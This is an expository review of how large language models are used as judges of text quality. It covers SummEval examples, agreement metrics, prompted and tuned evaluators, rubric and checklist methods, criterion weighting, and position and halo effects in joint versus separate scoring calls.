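# Prompting with criteria or training a dedicated evaluator: cost, consistency and reproducibility in LLM-based text evaluation

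## What an LLM evaluator does and how it is tested

An LLM evaluator, or LLM judge, is a large language model that reads text and judges its quality by giving a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two candidates. Developers use them to compare models, filter training data and supply rewards when training other models, where paying people to read every output would be slow and expensive. A *prompted evaluator* is a general-purpose model that follows instructions and criteria in its prompt, while a *tuned evaluator* is a model trained further on examples of evaluation. Which of them performs better, and at what cost, depends a good deal on how one measures performance.

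### One news story, three summaries

Much of the work on automatic evaluation relies on a single dataset of news summaries, *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020). It contains summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles, with one summary of each article from each of 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Coherence is how well the sentences form an organised account. Consistency is whether the article supports every statement in the summary. Fluency is the grammar and readability of individual sentences. Relevance is the choice of content, with a penalty for padding and repetition.

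One of the articles is about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover while a tourist filmed. Three of its summaries received the following scores.

| Average score, experts / crowd workers | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear and complete | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 |
| B: confused pronouns, false statements | 2.7 / 3.2 | 2.0 / 3.4 | 4.7 / 3.4 | 3.7 / 4.0 |
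| C: accurate but repetitive | 3.3 / 3.0 | 5.0 / 3.2 | 1.7 / 2.8 | 4.3 / 3.2 |

Summary B opens with the tourist and continues with "he lost his footing", so the wrong man seems to fall. It then describes the incident as "caught on a manhole cover". Each sentence reads well enough on its own, so the summary scores 4.7 for fluency but 2.0 for consistency. Summary C gets the facts right but ends with "caught on camera camera camera". A single overall grade would hide the difference between these two failures, which is the main argument for separate criteria.

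An LLM evaluator receives roughly the same material as the experts. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of evaluators for natural language generation (NLG), includes a typical prompt. The prompt contains a task description, the SummEval definition of consistency, a 1-to-5 scale, an article and a summary. The article reports that Paul Merson had resumed a row with the footballer Andros Townsend after Townsend came on late in a match. The summary instead states that "Paul Merson was brought on with only seven minutes remaining". The model returns a rating of 2 and a short explanation. To test the evaluator, researchers repeat this for every summary and criterion and compare the ratings with the experts' scores.

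Most such tests compare the evaluator's score with the score from human raters, the *human label*, which is less reliable than it looks. In SummEval, agreement among the experts was only 0.41 in the first round, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which the experts rechecked their outlying scores and could see one another's scores, so the final labels are partly negotiated. The crowd workers' average scores showed almost no correlation with the experts'. The same problem occurs in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes an evaluator that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

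### Why word counting gave way

Before LLMs, the standard automatic measure for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. It is quick and gives the same score every time. However, it penalises good paraphrases and barely penalises summary B, which reuses most of A's words but says the wrong man was tripped up.

The reference summaries are also a problem. The SummEval experts gave them 3.26 for coherence, well below the 4.16 they gave a baseline that copies the article's first three sentences, so resembling a reference is weak evidence of quality. When Fabbri and colleagues ranked the systems by ROUGE-L, a common ROUGE variant, and by the experts' coherence scores, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07). Some variants correlated much better with the experts' consistency scores, up to 0.71, possibly because the systems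 of that period copied so much from the article that overlap and accuracy went together.

LLM evaluators need no reference text and can work to a stated criterion. *Leveraging Large Language Models for NLG Evaluation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports average correlations with human scores on SummEval of 0.19 for ROUGE-1, which counts overlapping words, 0.47 for UniEval, a trained evaluator, and 0.51 for G-Eval, which prompts GPT-4 with written criteria. These models are old and 0.51 is a modest correlation, but both evaluators clearly outperformed ROUGE-1, and the trained one was not far behind the prompted one.

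### Scores, choices and rubrics

In *pointwise* judging, the evaluator rates one text at a time, for example by giving summary B a 2 for consistency. In *pairwise* judging, it compares A and B and picks the better one. People often find pairwise judging easier, and nobody has to decide what a 3 means. However, a pairwise verdict doesn't show whether both texts are bad, and the number of comparisons grows quickly, since 16 summaries of one article make 120 possible pairs. Some evaluators also favour whichever text comes first (or second), so careful testers run each pair in both orders.

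The criteria are usually set out in a *rubric*, a written list that often describes each score level and gives each criterion a weight. The verdicts can be levels on a scale or yes-or-no checks. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used yes-or-no checks for chemistry answers and chatbots' health advice, and ordered levels for learner essays, dialogue and other replies.

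### Three ways to count agreement

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the human label, so an evaluator that picks the human-preferred text in 70 of 100 pairs has 70% accuracy. This measure is easy to interpret, but it can also easily be inflated. On HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies with human ratings, Rao and Callison-Burch found that a rule giving fixed answers without reading the replies had 60.0% accuracy, while the three prompted evaluators in their main comparison had between 39.2% and 54.6%.

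*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement one would expect by chance, $p_e$, given how often each rater uses each answer:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose the experts call 90 of 100 summaries consistent and an evaluator answers "consistent" every time. Its accuracy is 90%, but chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is zero. Real cases are less extreme. One study in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* had raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, which is moderate by a common convention that treats 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. For ordered scales, researchers often use a *weighted* kappa, which penalizes larger errors more. With quadratic weights, the penalty for giving a 4 instead of a 5 is one unit, and the penalty for giving a 2 is nine.

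How much correcting for chance lowers an agreement score depends on the data. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 prompted evaluators on several benchmarks. On JudgeBench, where each pair contains one objectively correct answer, GPT-4o matched the label 66.7% of the time with a kappa of 0.31, about what one would expect if random guessing gets half the pairs right. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, they found gaps of 34 to 41 points between raw agreement and kappa, which they attributed to chance. Chance seems to explain only part of these gaps. With three equally common labels (first, second, tie), correcting for it would lower 85% agreement to a kappa of about 0.78, but they report about 0.5. Their raw figure excludes pairs that humans called a tie, and those ties probably account for much of the remaining difference.

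*Rank correlation* measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the texts, regardless of the scores themselves. Kendall's tau, one version, is the share of text pairs that the raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1. On coherence, the experts ranked the palace summaries A, C, B and the crowd workers ranked them A, B, C. They agree on two of the three pairs, so tau is 0.33. Spearman's correlation, which is calculated from the differences between ranks, gives 0.5 for the same data. The ROUGE-L figure of 0.07 and the G-Eval figure of 0.51 should not be compared directly, because the first concerns the order of whole systems, each averaged over 100 articles, and the second concerns individual summaries.

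Correlation also fails to detect when an evaluator scores every text one point too low, because the order of the texts stays the same. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, compared 54 prompted models with human scores for answers to questions. On Pearson correlation, which has the same limitation, 36 of them reached the bar of 0.80. Only 27 of those also agreed with the human raters, by kappa, about as well as the raters agreed with one another. Such harshness is common. On six of the seven sets with graded levels in Rao and Callison-Burch, every prompted evaluator gave lower levels on average than the human raters did. This may do no harm if someone only wants to know which of two systems writes better summaries, but it is a serious defect for someone who rejects every text scored below 4.

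### One evaluator for everything

SummEval covers one task with four criteria. A company with a chatbot needs to evaluate summaries, code, legal drafts and medical answers, each by its own criteria. *Unified evaluation* is the goal of using one evaluator for all of these, and Li and colleagues listed it among the field's open problems in 2024. By then people were using language models for programming and open-ended requests, while most evaluators still covered a few tasks and a fixed list of qualities. Li and colleagues found two attempts promising. MT-Bench used GPT-4 to grade conversations in several domains, though on few qualities and for only two turns. Auto-J, a tuned evaluator with 13 billion parameters, had been validated in 58 scenarios. Li and colleagues called for a broader evaluation protocol and saw great potential in better datasets for training unified models.

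An evaluator should, at a minimum, accept whatever criterion a user writes. A prompted general model does this almost by construction, and some tuned evaluators take a rubric as part of their input. A stronger demand is that the evaluator's verdicts be about as trustworthy on one task as on the next, and whether evaluators can meet it remains an open question. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 were nearly level on MT-Bench, with kappas of 0.47 and 0.49, but scored 0.28 and 0.88 on JudgeBench. Someone who chose the cheaper model based on its MT-Bench result would not have foreseen the large gap on JudgeBench.

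Tuned evaluators have a similar difficulty. In the journal edition of their survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn that training can go badly when one model has to learn too many evaluation settings. Auto-J had trouble with explicit criteria, and CritiqueLLM had trouble with reference answers. Three other tuned evaluators showed different results, and the survey does not resolve the disagreement.

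### Two choices that people run together

An evaluator can be prompted or tuned, depending on its training, and closed or open-weight, depending on how people can access it. Anyone can download, store and run an *open-weight* model, while a closed model can be used only through its owner's service. Evaluators exist in all four combinations.

| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | GPT-4, in Huang and colleagues; Gemini 3.8 Flash, in Rao and Callison-Burch | Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, in Han and colleagues |
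| Tuned | Jev, in Rao and Callison-Burch | JudgeLM 7B and Auto-J 13B, in Huang and colleagues; Decider 27B, in Rao and Callison-Burch |

Jev and the Decider are *decision models*, tuned evaluators that return probabilities over the permitted answers and write no explanation.

Much of the literature compares the top left cell with the bottom right. The best-known example, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024), compares four open, tuned evaluators of 7 to 13 billion parameters with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, but it is almost certainly many times larger. If GPT-4 does better, the design cannot show whether that is because tuning narrows a model or because a bigger model understands more. GPT-4 also supplied the labels for two of the four evaluators' own test sets, so "accuracy" on those sets means agreement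 with GPT-4, not with humans. The study's choice of models is typical. Most of the dozen tuned evaluators that Gao and colleagues list have fewer than 14 billion parameters, and their builders usually aimed to get close to GPT-4.

Comparisons that change one thing at a time are rarer and more useful. Han and colleagues tested openness by giving 43 open and 11 closed models the same job with the same kind of prompt, and the three with the highest correlations were all open. The margins were tiny and the job was fairly easy (checking an answer against a known correct answer), but openness itself did not seem to reduce performance. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) held size constant by comparing Kev-4B, an open decision model, with Qwen3.5-4B, a prompted general model of the same size. When Qwen answered straight away, the two were statistically indistinguishable on four of five benchmarks.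 When it could reason at length before answering, it reached 84.0% on JudgeBench against 68.3% for Kev-4B. The number of parameters does not explain that gap, which points to a variable missing from the two-by-two table, namely whether the evaluator reasons before giving its verdict.

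## The case for prompting a general model with written criteria

A developer can use a prompt to specify which quality the model judges, what each score means, whether it reasons before it answers and what form the answer takes. Advocates of prompted evaluators think that writing these instructions is most of the work of building an evaluator, because a capable general model can already distinguish good writing from bad and only needs to be told which qualities count.

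### The parts of a prompt

A prompt for judging the consistency of a news summary might look like this:

```
TASK
Below are a news article and a summary of it.
Judge the summary on one criterion.

CRITERION: CONSISTENCY
The article supports every statement in the summary.
Ignore grammar, style and length.

A general model can be prompted with written criteria, such as a five-point scale for judging a summary's accuracy against the source article. A summary scores 5 if the article supports every statement, 4 if one minor detail is wrong or unsupported, 3 if one important statement or several details are wrong, 2 if two or more important statements are wrong, and 1 if it gets the main event wrong.

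ARTICLE
[article text]

SUMMARY
[summary text]

ANSWER
First quote the statement with the weakest support.
Then give the score.
{"statement": "...", "score": 1 to 5}
```

The task description covers what the texts are and what the model has to do with them. The criterion definition has two parts, and the second, which excludes style, matters as much as the first. Without it, the model might take marks off summary C of the palace story for repeating the word "camera".

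Level descriptions are the hardest part to write. Levels 1 and 2 above overlap, so a person could defend either score for summary B, which has two important errors, one of them about who slipped, the main event. Adding the line "if two levels fit, choose the lower" would settle it. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents an open-source toolkit for rubric evaluation, borrows a rule from educational testing that levels should describe what a reader can observe. "Cites at least three peer-reviewed sources" is a usable level, while "demonstrates excellent research" leaves each rater to decide what excellent means.

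The order of the answer also matters. A language model writes one token at a time, so a quotation or explanation can influence the score only if it comes first. Autorubric's default format puts the verdict before a short explanation, so Rao and Callison-Burch warn that such explanations are rationalisations after the fact.

When there are several criteria, the developer usually combines the scores $s_i$ into a total, using a weight $w_i$ for each:

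$$\text{total} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The choice of weights can change which summary ranks higher. With equal weights, the experts' scores for the palace story put the accurate but repetitive summary C ahead of the fluent but false summary B, by 3.6 to 3.3. Tripling the weight of consistency widens C's lead to 4.05 against 2.85. Tripling the weight of fluency instead puts B ahead, by 3.75 to 2.95.

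### How the methods developed

The first of the well-known methods, *GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023), scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, instead of asking the model for a verdict. The model calculates this probability word by word, given an instruction and the source material. The assumption is that, after an instruction to write a coherent summary, a coherent summary will be more probable than an incoherent one. The criterion therefore affects the score only indirectly, by changing the probability of the words.

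*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) treats evaluation as filling in a form. A person writes the task description and the criterion, and the model writes the evaluation steps, such as identifying the article's main points and checking whether the summary presents them in a logical order. These steps go into the prompt with the article and the summary, and the model fills in a score.

Two habits of the models made the raw scores less useful. The models tended to give one favourite number, often 3 on a five-point scale, and they gave whole numbers even when the prompt requested decimals. Many texts therefore tied. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by using the probability $p(s)$ that the model assigned to each possible score $s$:

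$$\text{score} = \sum_s p(s) \times s$$

If the model gives a summary probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for the scores 3, 4 and 5, the weighted average is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2. Another summary, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, gets 3.8. Both would get a 4 if only the most likely score counted. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues ran each request 20 times and used the frequency of each score instead. For the first summary, the probabilities above would correspond to two 3s, twelve 4s and six 5s.

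These refinements had small effects. The reported average Spearman correlation on SummEval was 0.514 for the full method with GPT-4, 0.502 without the probabilities and 0.500 without the generated steps. The choice of model mattered much more. With GPT-3.5, G-Eval reached 0.401, slightly below the 0.417 for GPTScore with the same model, so form-filling did better than likelihood scoring only when it used GPT-4.

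G-Eval needs a separate request for each criterion. *LLM-Eval* (Lin and Chen, 2023), which evaluates conversations, needs only one request per text. Its prompt contains a single schema that lists all the qualities, and the model returns every score at once, though the scores may then influence one another.

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) then broke up the criterion itself, replacing the five-point scale with a checklist. People first divide a criterion into parts, so that fluency becomes formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. Lee and colleagues left this step to people because models tended to mix up neighbouring criteria, such as coherence and fluency. People then write a seed question for each part, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?". GPT-4o adds variations and more specific versions, such as whether the proper nouns are spelled correctly,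 and filters out questions that overlap or stray from the definition. The final SummEval checklists had about 25 questions per criterion. The evaluator answers yes or no to each, and the score is the share of yes answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

Lee and colleagues tested the checklist method with 12 models and compared it with a plain version of G-Eval that used one answer per text and no probabilities. On SummEval, all 12 models did better with the checklist, and the average Spearman correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.48. Models that did poorly with G-Eval gained the most. Mistral Small rose from 0.18 to 0.45, while GPT-4 Turbo rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. On a set of dialogues, two of the models did worse with the checklist.

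The larger effect was on agreement between models. Among three large open models, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, rose from 0.16 to 0.67 on SummEval. Part of this rise comes from the measure, since it counts a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement, which puts a five-point scale at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues report that the change of format doesn't explain the whole gain. Among the small models, kappa rose only from 0.10 to 0.24, so a checklist does not make every model interchangeable.

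A checklist also changes what the evaluator measures. Three people applied the SummEval checklists by hand to 20 summaries, and their totals correlated at 0.69 with the original human scores. That is high, but answering 25 questions doesn't measure quite the same thing as giving one overall mark, and it isn't obvious which to trust. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi and colleagues (2025) found that even checklist items that correlated weakly with human scores often matched criteria that people had written. They take this as a sign that the human scoring may be inconsistent.

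More basically, yes-or-no questions can't record that a text meets a criterion only in part, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. If the first half of a long report is clear and the second half is muddled, neither "yes" nor "no" is a good answer to whether the report is clear.

### Current practice

By 2026 developers could get most of these methods as ready-made software. *AutoChecklist* (2026) offers ten published ways of generating and scoring checklists behind one interface, with weighted and unweighted totals. Autorubric covers a wider range of criteria. Each criterion can be a yes-or-no check, a set of ordered levels or a set of unordered categories, and its weight can be negative. Where at least one weight is positive, the total is

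$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. For a check, $v_i$ is 1 if the text meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a rubric for replies to customers has checks worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and a penalty of 2 points for inventing a company policy. A reply that passes the first two checks but invents a policy scores (3 + 2 − 2) / 6 = 0.5.

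Autorubric sends each criterion in a separate call to keep the judgement on one from affecting the others. The model can mark a criterion as impossible to assess, for instance because an attachment is missing, and by default Autorubric then leaves it out of the calculation. Developers can add graded examples to the prompt, use a panel of several models, or switch on longer reasoning, though Rao and Callison-Burch consider the evidence for longer reasoning mixed.

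They tested the toolkit on 1,240 students' answers to chemistry exam questions, which human graders had marked against 27 yes-or-no criteria. On the 819 decisions in the test portion, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the graders 78.0% of the time without examples and 80.7% with five examples per criterion. In earlier work, Sonkar and colleagues reported 70.9% for GPT-4 and 86.8% for RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on the same questions. The RoBERTa result counts against prompting, although a team can only train such a model if it already has many marked answers.

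Most of the toolkit's optional safeguards made little difference in a second test, on 80 chatbot conversations. The full default setup beat a bare prompt by 3.1 percentage points with Gemini 3 Flash, 2.7 with GPT-5.4 nano and 0.2 with Llama 3.1 8B. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each setup only once, so differences of this size could be noise. The models differed far more from one another. Under the default setup, Gemini agreed with the labels 60.4% of the time, GPT-5.4 nano 51.0% and Llama 19.4%.

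### Deciding how much each criterion counts

CheckEval gives every checklist question the same weight, a common practice that can produce badly wrong results. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan et al., 2026) describes two responses to a question about the capital of France. One correctly answers Paris. The other names the wrong city but scores higher under equal weights because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem, because a response can get credit several times for the same strength.

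When Yang and colleagues asked a model to weight the criteria, accuracy barely changed, and on two of six benchmarks it fell below the result for equal weights. Their own method only requires a model to decide which criterion in each pair is more important for the user's request. The model compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a preference counts only if both answers agree.

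The results go into a table in which a preferred criterion gets a fixed ratio, say 2, over the other, the reverse entry gets 1/2, and an undecided pair gets 1. If factual accuracy beats completeness and tone, and completeness beats tone, the table is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weights $w$ form the principal eigenvector of this table, $A$, which means that multiplying them by $A$ only rescales them ($Aw = \lambda w$, with the largest possible $\lambda$). Here they are about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, for example if accuracy is ranked above completeness, completeness above tone and tone above accuracy, the model repeats them, given its earlier answers.

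Yang and colleagues tested the weights by checking how often the better response in a pair got the higher total. Accuracy was between 1.3 and 4.2 percentage points higher than with equal weights on all six benchmarks. The largest gain, from 72.0% to 76.2%, was on a set of requests with precise instructions. They chose the method's settings separately for each benchmark, which probably inflates these figures a little, but the advantage over equal weights held for every ratio they tried from 2 upwards. Comparing ten criteria takes 90 queries per round, but the resulting weights can be reused for every response to the same request.

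### What advocates see in it

The main advantage of a prompted evaluator is that it needs no training data. Suppose an insurer wants to check the letters it sends to explain refused claims, but has no graded examples. Someone who knows the work can write five criteria in an afternoon and start scoring. The insurer still needs some human labels to check the scores, but fewer than it would need to train an evaluator.

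Criteria also change, often because people only discover what they want when they see the first scores. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes Attune, a tool in which users type requests into a chat, such as a complaint about the scores. A model rewrites the scoring instructions to fit, using any records the user has selected as examples, and the tool then scores all the records again. With a tuned evaluator, a similar change may require new examples and another training run. However, scores from before and after a rewrite are no longer comparable, and even a rewording that seems harmless can shift them.

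Advocates also value criteria that people can read. If a letter fails, its author can see which criterion it failed and argue about it. Knowing which criteria failed can also help improve a system. Rao and Callison-Burch had Llama 3.1 8B write peer reviews of ten scientific papers, and an evaluator graded the reviews on ten checks. With a vague one-line instruction, the reviews scored 0.47. After a second model rewrote the instruction using the list of failed checks, the score rose to 0.85, about the same as the 0.82 for an instruction written by experts. However, the same evaluator found the faults and graded the result. With a different grader and new reviews, the score rose by less, from 0.58 to 0.74.

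Two models can apply the same readable rules differently. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade the reports of three AI research systems against 931 expert-written checks. Both models ranked the systems in the same order, but one system scored 0.62 with Claude and 0.77 with Gemini. With a pass mark of 0.7, that system would have failed under Claude and passed under Gemini.

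Finally, a prompted evaluator improves whenever its underlying model does, and upgrading only requires changing the model's name in the request. G-Eval, for example, overtook the trained evaluator UniEval on SummEval only when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5. In the chemistry results, the newer model also did better. Gemini 3 Flash beat the older GPT-4 by seven points without any examples, though the prompts were not identical.

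Newer models don't always evaluate better, though. In Liu and colleagues' tests on dialogue, GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-3.5 (0.588 against 0.585). When Lee and colleagues ran the plain G-Eval prompt on SummEval, the newer GPT-4o scored only 0.32, against 0.51 for GPT-4 Turbo. With checklists, the two scored 0.50 and 0.52. A prompt that suits one model may not suit its successor, so a team that switches models has to test the evaluator again.

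### Do the written criteria drive the score?

The whole case depends on the model judging by the criteria in the prompt. It could instead judge the general quality of a text and give nearly the same score for every criterion. Nobody would notice this with a summary that is good or bad in every respect.

In a partial test of how much the instructions matter, Liu and colleagues reduced the prompt to a request for a score from 1 to 5 on each named quality, removing the task description, the definitions and the generated steps. The reported average on SummEval fell only from 0.514 to 0.479. But those averages don't match the four criterion figures published beside them, which average 0.536 and 0.465. The drop calculated from those figures is about 0.07, twice the reported one, with the largest loss on consistency.

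Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, using eight datasets with human scores on 34 criteria, covering summaries, dialogue, stories, reasoning and general problem-solving. They gave each evaluator increasingly detailed instructions. The generic prompt contained only a request for a quality score. The next prompt added the criterion's name, such as "logicality", and the full version added a definition and a description of every level.

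For comparison, they used a measure with no prompt about quality at all. *Perplexity* expresses how surprising a text is to a model, given only the task. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid \text{task}, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

so if the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Lower values mean more predictable text. This is close to GPTScore without the instruction about quality, and it gives a text the same number whichever criterion the human raters were scoring. The table shows the Pearson correlations with human scores, averaged over all criteria. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo have no figures for perplexity.

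| Model | Perplexity only | Generic prompt | Criterion name | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Mistral | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Naming the criterion helped five of the six models. Also defining it and describing the levels added almost nothing for GPT-4 Turbo, helped the two smallest models and made Phi-3 worse. For the four open models, the full rubric averaged 0.34, only slightly more than the 0.30 for perplexity, which doesn't depend on the criterion.

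The averages hide large differences between criteria. Perplexity had a higher correlation than the full rubric on fluency (0.430 against 0.312) and readability (0.731 against 0.341), so definitions seem to add little for qualities like these. On harmlessness, however, the correlation rose from 0.486 with the generic prompt to 0.749 when the prompt named the criterion and 0.928 with the full rubric. Detailed rubrics also helped with stories, where the criteria were less conventional, and raised the correlation on one set from 0.273 to 0.340. For logical correctness, the model mattered more than the instructions. GPT-4 reached 0.68 and Llama 3 70B only 0.34, and Murugadoss and colleagues suspect that a model has to be able to solve a problem to grade the solution.

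This evidence weakens the premise but doesn't refute it. Pearson correlation ignores uniform harshness or leniency, which level descriptions are in large part meant to prevent. A rubric that only stopped an evaluator from marking every text one point too low would have shown no benefit in this study. Most of the criteria were also familiar, such as fluency and relevance, and a model can interpret these from their names alone. By contrast, no model could guess from a request to judge quality that the insurer requires a refusal letter to cite the relevant policy clause.

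Another result suggests that a model's own preferences affect its scores. Liu and colleagues used G-Eval to score summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's summaries got higher scores on average, even where human judges had preferred the freelancer's summary. They suggest that a model may apply the same idea of quality when writing and judging. However, the human judges barely agreed with one another on these comparisons, so their preferences are a weak standard.

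The chatbot conversations in *Autorubric* offer a more direct test with a newer model, because some of them combine opposite qualities, such as a false answer in natural prose. An evaluator that judged only by overall impression would do badly on accuracy, naturalness or both. Gemini 3 Flash did fairly well on each, with a kappa of 0.64 for factual accuracy and a weighted kappa of 0.72 for naturalness. A language model, not people, assigned the labels, so these figures show how well two models agree when telling the qualities apart. Gemini did less well on response length. It identified 70% of the replies labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long, although the rubric included both categories.

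## Judging criteria together or one at a time

A developer with several criteria can ask for all the verdicts in one request, a *joint call*, or send a separate request for each criterion. LLM-Eval uses joint calls, while G-Eval and Autorubric use separate calls. Joint calls are cheaper because separate calls send the same text again for every criterion. Developers usually accept the extra cost of separate calls because verdicts given together may influence one another. There is good evidence of this influence, but much less evidence that separate calls make the verdicts more accurate.

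### The halo effect

The *halo effect* is the tendency for a rater's opinion of one quality to spread to the others. The psychologist Edward Thorndike documented it in human ratings in 1920, and Rao and Callison-Burch cite it as one reason they judged criteria separately in their main tests. Summary B of the palace story reads well but gets the facts wrong, so a rater who liked its prose might score its consistency too high. The crowd workers' scores for B look a little like this, since they all fall between 3.2 and 4.0, while the experts' scores range from 2.0 to 4.7. However, careless rating would produce the same flat pattern.

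When a language model scores several criteria in one call, its earlier scores can also influence the later ones. If it scores fluency first, for example, its context already contains "fluency: 5" when it scores consistency. Using a separate call for each criterion removes the earlier score but only part of the halo effect, because the model still reads the whole summary, and good prose can itself raise the consistency score.

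Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024, *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*) designed 18 types of change to a text, each aimed at a particular aspect of quality, and concluded that the models of the time confused criteria. Scoring the criteria together in one call might reduce this confusion. A model given only the definition of coherence may take marks off for bad grammar, but may be less likely to if it is also given a separate criterion for fluency.

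### Where a criterion stands in the list

If earlier verdicts affect later ones, a criterion's score should depend on its place in the prompt. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* with six open-weight models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families. The models scored 400 SummEval summaries on four criteria and 96 short stories on six, including empathy and surprise. They scored all the criteria for a text in one call, from 1 to 5 and without explanations, and repeated this many times with the criteria in different orders. The summaries used eight orders, made by rotating the list and its reverse, so that every criterion appeared twice in each position.

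A criterion's position had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of the 60 combinations of model and criterion. The score gap between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points, depending on the model and the dataset. The largest gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on one of the SummEval criteria, which is enough to move many summaries across a pass mark of 4.

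These gaps aren't necessarily halo effects. A model might give lower scores to whichever criterion comes last, regardless of what it wrote before, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. The gaps also matter less than their size suggests, because a shift that affects every text equally doesn't change the ranking. Xu and colleagues compared the average score over different orders with the average over the same number of runs in one fixed order. Varying the order brought the scores closer to human ratings for every model on both datasets, but the improvement was significant in only six of the twelve cases. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.201 to 0.290 for GPT-OSS-20B on stories, but by less than 0.01 for Qwen3.5-27B on either dataset.

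Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones, so a developer who wants to keep joint calls can shuffle the criteria and average a few runs. However, this quickly uses up the savings. For a summary with four criteria, eight joint calls cost more than four separate ones.

Separate calls also have an order problem, because a prompt with one criterion may still list a description for each score. When Xu and colleagues rotated these descriptions, Gemma 3 27B chose the last one 31.4% of the time on SummEval and the first one 11.5% of the time. Without position bias, both figures would be 20%. Averaging over rotated lists, instead of always using the order 1 to 5, changed which candidate response ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the model and dataset.

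### Both kinds of call on the same pairs

The position experiments show that separate calls avoid an error that joint calls make, but they don't show that separate calls agree better with people. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared joint and separate calls directly. Its benchmark has 2,205 pairs of chatbot responses to 243 instructions in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian Bokmål and Yoruba. Just over half of the pairs are in English. For each pair, an annotator picked the better response or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice.

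One instruction asks what Chris Tucker's first film was. Response A correctly gives *House Party 3*. Response B names *Friday*, then corrects itself and names *Panther*, which is also wrong. The annotator preferred A for truthfulness and overall quality and rated the responses as tied on the other three criteria. An evaluator with a strong halo effect would probably have preferred A for relevance and naturalness too.

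Twelve prompted evaluators judged every pair in joint calls and in separate calls, with and without short written reasons before the verdicts. They ranged from the small Phi-4-mini to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all of them date from 2025 or earlier. The main measure was *macro-F1*, which gives the three possible answers (A, B and tie) equal importance however often each occurs. For each answer,

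$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the evaluator's uses of that answer that match the human label, and $R$ is the share of the human labels with that answer that the evaluator finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the three values. Like kappa, it gives little credit for always choosing the commonest answer. If 90 of 100 pairs are ties, answering "tie" every time gives a macro-F1 of only about 32%. This matters in PRIMEAPE, where ties make up 94.6% of the safety labels.

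| Change in macro-F1, in points | All twelve evaluators | Seven most reliable |
|---|---|---|
| From joint to separate calls, no reasons | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| From joint to separate calls, with reasons | −3.0 | −2.3 |
| Adding reasons to joint calls | +1.4 | 0.0 |
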